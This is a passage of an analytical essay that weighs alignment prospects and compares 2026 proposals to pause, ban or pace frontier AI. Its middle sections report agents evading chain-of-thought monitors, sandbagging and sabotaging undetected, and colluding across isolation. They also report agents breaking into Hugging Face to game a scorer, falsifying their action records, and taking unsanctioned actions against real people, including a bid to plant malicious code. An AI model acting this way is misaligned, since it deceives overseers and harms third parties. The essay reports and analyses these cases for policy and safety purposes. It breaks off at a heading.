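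Yampolskiy quotes a writer named Baumann, who put the chance of successful alignment at about 90 percent, or 80 percent after allowing for other people's views. Baumann reasons that only one of many possible approaches has to work, and that people will spend heavily on the problem once it is obviously serious. He also says developers can set an AI's goals at will, which no employer can do with an employee, but this assumes that somebody has already solved inner alignment.

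The philanthropist Holden Karnofsky makes a more detailed case for hope in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. One hope is "digital neuroscience", or reading a system's aims from its internal workings. He gives researchers roughly even odds of detecting deception and unintended aims this way if very powerful AI is less than a decade off, and better odds if they have several decades. However, if developers discard every system whose workings look dangerous, they may select systems whose workings only look safe.

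Karnofsky also hopes that developers will limit what their systems aim at. They could train a programming AI to write the code a particular human would write, instead of whatever code best achieves a goal, which would leave it less room for dangerous strategies. Such a system might even do alignment research for its successors. But he expects systems without these limits to be more powerful eventually, so this works only if developers keep the limits until they can make the stronger systems safe.

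His remaining hope is to have AI systems check one another, so that human interests win out even if no single system is trustworthy. He thinks all three hopes are much more promising if developers are cautious than if they race. He has little sympathy for anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover below 10 percent or above 90 percent.

Some sceptics reject the premise that superintelligence is near. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, researchers have more time, and a sacrifice now might be premature. But he doubts only one route to powerful AI and is pursuing another himself, and developers would need separate evidence that a superintelligence built another way was aligned. Weaker systems could also cause harm even if language models never reach human-level intelligence.

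### What nobody has shown

MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes two leading researchers at OpenAI, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote in 2023 that they had no solution for steering a potentially superintelligent AI. They attributed this to the limits of human supervision.

The claim that no method works beyond human ability is false if taken literally. Chess programs are far better than any human and reliably play to win. Developers could give them that goal because anyone can check who won a game. The claim is much more plausible for work whose results people cannot check.

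Frontier models are not superintelligent, so good behaviour from them cannot settle whether an adequate solution exists, but it can show whether safety is improving along with capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) argues that safety is improving in this way, citing results from GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 tasks like those its own staff give its coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found Astra better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope.

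However, OpenAI found that Astra is harder to monitor. Many models work through a problem in a written "chain of thought" before answering, and developers search this text for signs of misbehaviour. Astra includes incriminating information less often and has more control over what it writes there. Forkast puts this control at 60.9 percent, up from 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. According to The Stack, OpenAI calls the loss of monitorability "substantial" in Astra's system card, the technical report that accompanies the model's release.

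Most of these findings show how well Astra can evade monitoring when told to, which is very different from being inclined to do so. OpenAI has also seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text. But the loss of monitorability makes the good news harder to interpret. If a monitor caught half as large a share of misbehaviour as before, it would raise half as many flags even if the amount of misbehaviour hadn't changed. Monitors can also look at a model's actions, which are harder to disguise, so Astra may well have improved as much as OpenAI thinks, but the number of flags can't show whether it has.

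Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, raises the same difficulty. If a model can omit suspicions like the one o3 wrote down, the rate of awareness that researchers measure by reading its written reasoning is only a minimum.

Astra also uses "looped Transformers", a design that lets a model do more of its computation before it produces any text. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would follow its precedent and take the technique further, until humans could not read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for keeping models' reasoning monitorable. If these experts are right, competition could destroy one of the few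 tools developers have for overseeing their systems, even if every developer would prefer to keep it.

### The unauthorised actions of July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was running a test of hacking skill with tens of thousands of agents. Three outside researchers, two of them from the evaluation organisation METR, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

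Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents looked for ways to pass anyway. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to get information for the others. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, always on a small scale. Because there were about 1,300 very long transcripts, the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

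The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models, which it describes in its *Incident Report*. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to argue for it. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says the agents sometimes came close to succeeding.

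Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3 percent). This is weaker evidence about the two models than it looks. The runs were not independent, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort and later agents reused what it had left behind. AISI had also deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, but other agents broke the rules even with the instructions they needed. AISI cannot say to what extent the agents believed the people they targeted were fictional.

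The two incidents are good evidence that present training does not reliably keep capable agents within their instructions. They do not seem to be rare exceptions, since The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. Better security would help, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

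The incidents also count against Karnofsky's hope that AI systems will check one another. The agents at OpenAI cooperated across the barriers meant to separate them, and some put the group ahead of their own tasks. In the AISI test, an agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. But all of these agents were trying to pass the same kind of test. An agent rewarded for exposing another's cheating might behave differently.

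People disagree about how close this came to a catastrophe. One of the investigators gives her personal view in Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She feels that the incident is "more than 50%" of the way from the cheating of six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or opened answer files, to a full AI takeover. She expects agents to be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company within another six months. A commenter on her essay suggests that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and concealing things helped them do so. This explanation sounds milder but is not very reassuring, since MIRI's argument never required agents to have any motive beyond completing a task.

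None of this supports the claim that control is impossible. People discovered the behaviour, traced some of its causes and could remove several of them, for example by ensuring that every task has a legitimate solution. MIRI and the optimists disagree about whether people can remove the underlying tendency before agents become much better at hiding it.

### How much risk is acceptable

Whether a solution is adequate depends on how much risk people will tolerate. Suppose an alignment method left a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. Yampolskiy would reject it because he thinks partial safety is not enough. Yudkowsky would accept it in some circumstances. He writes that he would take a powerful AGI with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, if it carried out a task that stopped anyone else from destroying the world. He accepts this much risk because he thinks the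 alternative is almost certain death. With eight billion people alive, a 5 percent chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and people who could safely wait would have good reason to demand a much lower risk.

A stricter standard also requires much more evidence. Suppose a model completed 54,000 independent tasks without a serious failure. A statistician could say with 95 percent confidence only that it fails less often than about once in 18,000 tasks. At ten million tasks a day, that limit would still allow more than 500 serious failures. The estimate would also apply only to tasks like those in the test, and the test cannot include a real opportunity to seize power.

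Evidence from 2026 supports the claim that nobody has shown a working method, but it does not settle whether one can be found in time. The mathematical results show that a solution is impossible only under a standard of certainty that people do not apply to any other technology. The table lists what would refute each claim, along with some good news that would not.

| Claim | Would refute it | Would not refute it |
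|---|---|---|
| Control of a superintelligence is impossible | One superhuman general system with a proof that it keeps a stated safety property as it changes | Years of good behaviour by weaker systems |
| Control is possible but too far off | Methods that researchers fix in advance and that keep working, unrevised, on several much stronger generations, even against deliberately hidden goals | Fewer flags in one new model |
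| Nobody has shown a method that works beyond human ability | Supervisors who reliably catch planted errors in work they could not check unaided | Superhuman play in a game with a clear winner |

If the impossibility claim is about absolute certainty, it cannot be tested, because no experiment can show that a risk is zero. The claim that time is too short could be tested conclusively only by the first critical try itself, which would be too late to guide policy. Decisions about restraint therefore have to rest on the weaker evidence in the table, which developers could start collecting from their existing models.

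## Judging proposals to stop or prohibit development

The most direct response to the lack of a proven method is to stop building the systems that would need one. Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and legislators have proposed very different ways to do this. The proposals' names are a poor guide to their content, since two "pauses" can have less in common than a pause and a ban. A proposal is better judged by what it would forbid, where its threshold lies, how long it would last, who would enforce it and what would end it.

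It also matters which stage of development a proposal restricts. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that if someone has already trained a dangerous system, restrictions on training become less relevant and governments have to focus on inference (running the model). Most of the proposals restrict training but let people continue using existing models, which assumes that those models are safe enough to keep.

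### The 2023 letter and PauseAI

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The signatories wanted the laboratories to pause voluntarily, publicly and verifiably, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if that did not happen quickly. Developers would use the time to write shared safety rules, but the pause could end after six months even if nobody had written any.

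The threshold would have been hard to apply. Nobody knows exactly how powerful a system will be before training it, so a developer could have started a run in good faith and still exceeded the threshold. Outsiders could not easily use compute as a substitute measure either, because OpenAI had kept secret how much it used for GPT-4. In April 2023 the institute partly addressed this by recommending that governments regulate access to large amounts of compute, which inspectors can measure before a run begins.

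Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. The signatories asked for "at least" six months, which left room for a longer pause, but they did not say what would justify one.

No major laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Since then, the heads of several companies have spoken more favorably about slowing down. The senator's office quotes Musk as saying in December 2025 that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had paused too. Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Such offers are easy to make while nobody else is pausing, but they suggest that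 a rule binding everyone would meet less resistance than a voluntary pause.

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), which would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. A draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the letter's demand in its findings. Under the bill, however, companies could keep training more powerful models in their existing data centres, which the letter asked them to stop doing.

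PauseAI, a campaign group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. An international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites would enforce the treaty. Narrow tools, such as programs that look for cancer in medical images, would stay legal. The usual objection is that careful countries would stop and reckless ones would carry on. PauseAI replies that this is why it asks for a treaty rather than asking any one country to stop alone.

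### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would end only when scientists broadly agreed that developers could proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported development. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

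The Statement would prohibit only superintelligence, which it describes as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A system that did most of a company's AI research but was much worse than humans at other cognitive tasks, such as writing poetry, would remain legal. The prohibition has no fixed length, and the Statement doesn't specify who would enforce it.

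The ban lifts only when both exit conditions hold, and one can hold without the other. For example, many scientific bodies have concluded that approved genetically modified foods are as safe to eat as conventional ones, but public opposition has kept most of these crops out of European fields for decades. If superintelligence followed the same course, the ban would continue after scientists had withdrawn their objections. Supporters can argue that people have a right to refuse such a large change even if it is safe. Anyone who wants only to prevent a catastrophe would have to see the second condition as an added burden.

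Critics object that nobody could enforce the Statement as written, because no precise threshold separates a very capable general AI from a superintelligence. Developers train models that are each somewhat better than the last, so any developer could truthfully say that its next step was small. Russell, who signed the Statement, replied that it is not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures from an industry whose own leaders say their product might cause human extinction.

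Russell replies that developers should bear the burden of proof, as the makers of drugs and aircraft do. But a drug regulator reviews a particular drug and has a list of trials that the maker must run. For AI, somebody would still have to decide which training runs need approval and what evidence would be enough.

### The draft international agreement

A month later, researchers at MIRI published a detailed plan for such a prohibition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and includes the full text of a treaty.

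The agreement would forbid any new training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit would stop developers from training new models on the scale of several already in use, though people could keep using the existing ones. According to Scher and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train R1, and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 to train gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download.

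Scher and colleagues defend the low limit by pointing out that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and that setting it too high would be far worse than too low. They also expect algorithmic progress to make a model trained at 10^24 FLOP more capable by the time any treaty takes effect. Negotiators, and later the treaty's members, could change the limits.

The coalition could not enforce a limit on training without knowing where the chips are, so it would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Its members would search for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

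The chip limit is so tight because it forces anyone breaking the rules to either wait a long time or gather enough hardware for somebody to notice. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at the low precision that developers now use for some training. Sixteen of them running at half that speed would pass the lower threshold in about a week but would need about two years to reach the upper one. A thousand of them would reach the upper threshold in 12 days.

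Developers could still make progress through better methods, so the agreement would also restrict research. It would ban work that advances towards superintelligence and work that would make the agreement harder to verify. For example, a good way to train one model across hundreds of small, scattered groups of chips would make the 16-chip limit much easier to evade. Inspectors would monitor researchers through interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. Monitoring research is much harder than counting chips because researchers can develop ideas without buying anything.

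The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would govern the agreement and could admit other powerful states. The coalition would first use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against countries that refused to join or broke the rules, and would disrupt a project if necessary. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues say may take decades.

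They acknowledge that people would go without useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would lose money. They also admit that the agreement creates some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think it creates fewer than the present course does.

Scher and colleagues reply to people who would prefer licensing and regulation that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI. A licensing body can enforce a good test only if someone else has invented one. This reply is strong as long as nobody has shown an alignment method that works for AI beyond human ability, which was the last section's finding.

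A harder objection is that existing models may become more capable without new training. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* warns that limits on training compute may lose their effect if developers can make a model more capable by using more compute each time it runs. A model may solve a problem in a week that it couldn't solve in a minute. The agreement would help by restricting research and monitoring chips, but it would preserve access to current models, and their owners could use them for longer and longer tasks.

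Scher and colleagues partly concede the point. They believed their proposal would have been technically sufficient in late 2025, but warned that new capabilities or methods could make it less effective. Since then, OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra, and agents have broken into a company that was not part of their test. A government that adopted the agreement now would have to decide whether such models could stay in use, so the agreement would restrict running models as well as training them.

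### The Sanders–Casar bill

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence, with no exit condition, so only a later Congress could lift the ban. It would also pause the development of "advanced AI" until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has established safety rules.

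The sponsors raised their threshold for superintelligence within three weeks. On 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, defined superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, the definition had become a system that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", according to the sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate printed as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the American government.

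An AI system might do the work of an ordinary accountant, programmer and translator about as well as they do. The first definition would plausibly ban it permanently, since it matches human performance over a broad range of tasks. Under the second, it would probably avoid the permanent ban. Neither definition specifies whether "human" performance means that of an average person or that of the best expert in each field, a difference of many years of training.

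The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. These characteristics give regulators something to look for before a superintelligence exists. But existing models can deceive people, as some did when they falsified their records in July. If the department took "deceive" literally, it might have to ban most frontier models in use. Casar does not seem to want that. He has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hopes AI will lead to medical breakthroughs.

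After the pause, developers would submit their plans before starting work and need approval before releasing a model publicly. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order companies to modify a dangerous system, disconnect it from the internet or make it inoperable. Decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Their companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If MIRI is right that such a system would resist shutdown, this power would probably come too late to be useful.

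The sponsors present the bill partly as a way to hold companies to their own promises. Sanders's office notes in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause development if it advanced faster than their safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes one of the bill's supporters, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. He thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games."

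Some people in the technology industry object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. According to Roll Call, Casar answered that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for compulsory rules, but the objection was about foreign competitors, which an American law would not bind. Scher and colleagues, who want a far stricter halt than most people do, estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause.

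Although the bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements and export controls, its domestic restrictions would apply whether or not other countries agreed. That might be a sensible way to start negotiations, but if they failed, the United States would have a permanent ban that other countries did not share. The bill is unlikely to become law soon. The Los Angeles Times gives it long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence in the same month.

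### Chips that can run models but not train them

A law or treaty can stop being effective when a government changes its mind. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at institutions in the United States, Britain and Canada published a working paper on a pause that would depend on hardware. Two of them, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and the statistician William Fithian of the University of California, Berkeley, explained the plan in an interview with Nautilus.

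The proposal would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models and replace them with "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are of little practical use for training new ones. The pause would last about ten years and cover any new frontier model of the kind that OpenAI or Anthropic trains, whether humans or an earlier model did the training. The United States and China would both take part, hopefully with other states, and each would verify that the other was complying.

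A chip could run a model well and still be nearly useless for training one. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, but they differ in what else they require.

1. To run a model, the chip turns the user's words into numbers and passes them through the model's layers. Each layer multiplies them by its weights, the numbers that developers set during training. The final layer gives the next word. The weights stay the same throughout, and the chip can throw away most of its intermediate results as it goes.

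2. To train a model, the chip does all this and then compares the result with the right answer. It works backwards through every layer to find out how much each weight contributed to the error, so it has to have kept the intermediate results or calculate them again. It then changes every weight very slightly and starts again with new data. A large training run repeats this a vast number of times.

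3. Training therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic per word, but memory is a bigger obstacle. A model with 100 billion weights can run in about 100 gigabytes if each weight takes up one byte. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 1,600 gigabytes, because it also stores the corrections and running averages of past ones. The intermediate results come on top of that.

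4. Training also needs finer arithmetic. Suppose a chip can store weights only in steps of 0.01. It may still run the model quite well, but if training calls for a change of 0.0001, the chip will round it to zero and the model will learn nothing.

5. Finally, the chips in a training run have to combine their corrections after almost every step, so thousands of them need very fast connections. When a company runs many copies of a model, each copy can serve its own users without waiting for the others.

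A designer could therefore make training impractical by limiting memory, precision and the connections between chips, with much less effect on running models. Holliday describes a chip that restricts the operations training needs and specialises in those that inference needs. He adds that the chips could refuse to run any model that had not passed a safety standard. This check matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever worked. Making the attempts is inference, so a cheat with a few hidden training chips could do much of the work on inference-only ones. Because the weights change as training proceeds, a chip that accepts only approved models would reject each new version.

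The plan must also cover the training-capable chips that companies already own, since replacing them would take time. Governments would have to find and register nearly all of them. Fithian thinks this is feasible because the chips leave long paper trails. For example, a business that buys $10 million of computers has a strong reason to report the purchase because it can deduct the cost from its taxes. Inspectors would then verify that owners had configured the chips to make training hard.

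*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* explains how this might work. One method is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes. A company that only runs a model can reload the approved weights each time, but a company secretly training one would lose its new weights before it could finish copying them to other machines. Another method is for inspectors to verify a model's outputs by recalculating them, which leaves less than 0.01 percent of the traffic available for smuggling out other data. The post's author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find ways around such measures, if they can find any, unless AI systems greatly speed up the search. Setting up the measures might also take about a year, so governments would have to keep improving them after the pause began.

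The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that a government could enforce a temporary pause by requiring AI companies to use all their compute for inference. Companies could start doing this without new hardware. The organisation sees the requirement as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume.

The most obvious worry about the plan is cheating, especially during the first few years, when most chips could still train models. Fithian admits that the verification tools are unfinished but argues that they don't have to catch everything. He estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, and a project of that size would be very hard to hide. A cheater with 5,000 hidden chips of the same kind would need 20 times as long, or roughly seven to ten years, which is most of the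 pause. Algorithmic progress would shorten that time, so his argument is much stronger for the first years of the pause than for the last.

The supply of new chips is easier to control. Fithian notes that a single Dutch company makes all of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and a single German company makes their mirrors. China has tried to build its own complete supply chain, but he thinks it is still far from succeeding. He accepts that forcing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one, so the plan assumes that both governments want to pause if each can verify that the other is pausing too. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part. He adds that the United States could pause alone for a while, which might get China interested.

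The inference-only plan does little to address the danger that capabilities would keep rising during the pause. It would supply the world with efficient chips for running existing models, and running a model for longer may make it more capable. Holliday is right that a model could not train its successor on these chips, but it could still look for weaknesses in other people's software, or work out better training methods for people to use when the pause ended.

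The pause's ten-year length is also hard to adjust. If researchers solved alignment in the third year, factories would need time to start making training-capable chips again. The pause would also end after ten years even if alignment were still unsolved, unless governments extended it. This rigidity is partly intentional, since countries would have little reason to rely on a pause that anyone could cancel overnight.

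### How far each line is from danger

The capability level at which a proposal stops development affects how much time people would have to respond to a violation. *AI breakout time* argues that each new frontier model speeds up the work on its successor, so progress accelerates as dangerous capabilities get closer. Suppose it takes a year to get from 60 to 80 percent of the way to those capabilities and six months to cover the rest. Somebody who broke a pause at 60 percent would need 18 months to reach them, compared with six months for a pause at 80 percent.

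By this reasoning, a ban on superintelligence alone sets the limit in the worst place, because a developer could legally come within one training run of it. The Sanders–Casar bill tries to avoid this by adding a pause and a list of precursors. The draft agreement sets its limit well below the frontier, but this gives less protection than one would expect from the numbers, since a violator could still use existing stronger models to speed up its work. A lower limit also forbids more harmless work.

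| Proposal | What it would forbid | Threshold | Duration | Who enforces it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training more powerful systems | GPT-4, with no measure of power | At least six months | Laboratories, or governments if they fail to act | Time |
| PauseAI | Training the most powerful general AI | The most powerful general systems | Open-ended | An international agency under a treaty | Known ways to build them safely and keep them under democratic control |
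| 2025 Statement | Developing superintelligence | Significantly better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Open-ended | Nobody named | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
| Draft agreement | Large training runs, some research, unmonitored groups of chips | 10^24 FLOP; monitoring from 10^22; 16 H100 equivalents | Potentially decades | A coalition under the United States and China | Ability to develop superintelligence safely |
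| Sanders–Casar ban | Superintelligence and systems with precursor characteristics | Exceeds humans across most domains, or could disempower humanity | Permanent | A new federal department | Nothing short of a new law |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Developing advanced AI | "Advanced AI" | Until the rules are ready | Federal government | A working department with safety rules |
| Inference-only chips | Making training-capable chips and training frontier models | A new frontier model | About ten years | The United States and China, each verifying the other | Time |

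## Judging proposals to slow development without stopping it

Many people who fear that AI is moving too fast would rather pace it than halt it. Pacing is harder to define than a ban because it need not permanently ban any particular system. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing would involve, so opponents attack measures that nobody wants and supporters promise benefits that may never arrive. He likes the general idea because people could speed up development when they felt secure and slow it down when they didn't. Twelve days after he wrote this, Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave numbers for part of the idea.

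### The employees' letter and Amodei's essays

More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The AI Futures Project reports that they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The request was modest because the signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI down but left room for disagreement about when to do it. Zvi Mowshowitz describes the debate that followed in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, on the blog thezvi. People disagreed even about whether to prepare.

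Amodei went further on 12 September and called for a slowdown now. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI systems' growing ability to build their successors has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face, which convinced him that a group of agents with the same faults and greater skill could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

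He saw little sense in the 2023 call for a pause because he didn't know what researchers would have done with the time. Studying alignment on the models of that time seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models a "gold mine" by comparison. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities, and they spent it on alignment. His measures can be judged by whether they would gain that much time.

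The essay proposes three steps. Each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step, and Common Dreams' *Hit the Brakes* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI promising that his company would do the same.

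On 30 November Amodei published a sequel with five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the fullest summary of them:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they started to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
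3. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators, much as banks accept supervisors.
4. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to advance the models after it, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

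The power to block internal use is important because a company can use a model for research long before releasing it. A law that covered only releases would not restrict recursive self-improvement. Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause.

### How much time a waiting period would buy

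AI companies have used models for years to do routine jobs such as writing code that filters data. In the most extreme case, a model might build its successor, which would build its own, without any human understanding what was happening. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that this might increase the risk of humans losing control. It is hard to say where a regulator should draw the line between these two uses. A waiting period avoids the question by restricting when a company can use a model for AI development, however much of the work the model does. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

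The time gained depends on how much better the new model is at research. The figures here are only an illustration. Suppose the new model makes research *s* times faster than the old one, and the old one keeps working during a wait of *w* days. In that time the old model does as much research as the new one would have done in *w*/*s* days. The wait therefore delays the next generation by

*w* − *w*/*s* = *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

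A 90-day wait delays the next generation by 15 days if the new model makes research 1.2 times faster, and by 45 days if it makes research twice as fast. For a 60-day wait, the delays are 10 and 30 days. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which delays the next generation by 7 days if the new model makes research twice as fast.

The rule slows development most when self-improvement is strong, because a company then loses most by going back to the old model. Suppose the next generation needs 180 days of research at the old model's speed. If the new model is 1.2 times faster, a 90-day wait lengthens the work from 150 days to 165, which the company would hardly notice. If it is ten times faster, the same wait lengthens the work from 18 days to 99.

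The effect builds up over several generations. Suppose each model doubles the speed of research, each successor needs the same 180 days of work at the original speed, and every model has to complete its own wait before it can help. The table shows when each successor would be ready, in days after the company finishes the new model.

| | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First successor | 90 | 97 | 135 |
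| Second successor | 135 | 149 | 225 |
| Third successor | 158 | 179 | 270 |
| Fourth successor | 169 | 197 | 315 |

Without a wait, the models arrive faster and faster, and by day 180 the company could in theory have built any number of them, compared with one if it had to wait 90 days. Progress still accelerates with the wait, but people have much more time to notice and react.

These results depend on several assumptions that a company could undermine. The speed-up *s* has to cover everything that goes into a new generation. If research became a hundred times faster but the main training run still took two months, *s* would be far below a hundred. The formula also assumes that the company would otherwise use the new model at once and that it cannot rearrange its work. A 14-day wait would not delay a company that normally spends two weeks testing a model before using it. Other companies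 could use the wait to run long computations that the new model would not have sped up.

The exemption for safety work creates another gap. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that under Anthropic's version, safety work can start as soon as the company approves a model for internal use. Some of that work will also make models more capable. For example, a researcher who finds out why a model cheats on hard programming tasks may be able to train a model that programs better. A company might also avoid the wait by releasing many models, none of which counts as much more capable than the last. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a full wait.

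Even if companies followed the rule faithfully, it would gain less time than Amodei wants. At 45 days a generation, gaining one year would take about eight generations. The agency could lengthen the wait, but at the proposed length, the main benefit of the wait may be the chance to inspect a model before it influences its successors. Evaluators would have the full 60 to 90 days for that even if the next generation arrived only a week or two later than it otherwise would.

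### Limits on capability and on compute

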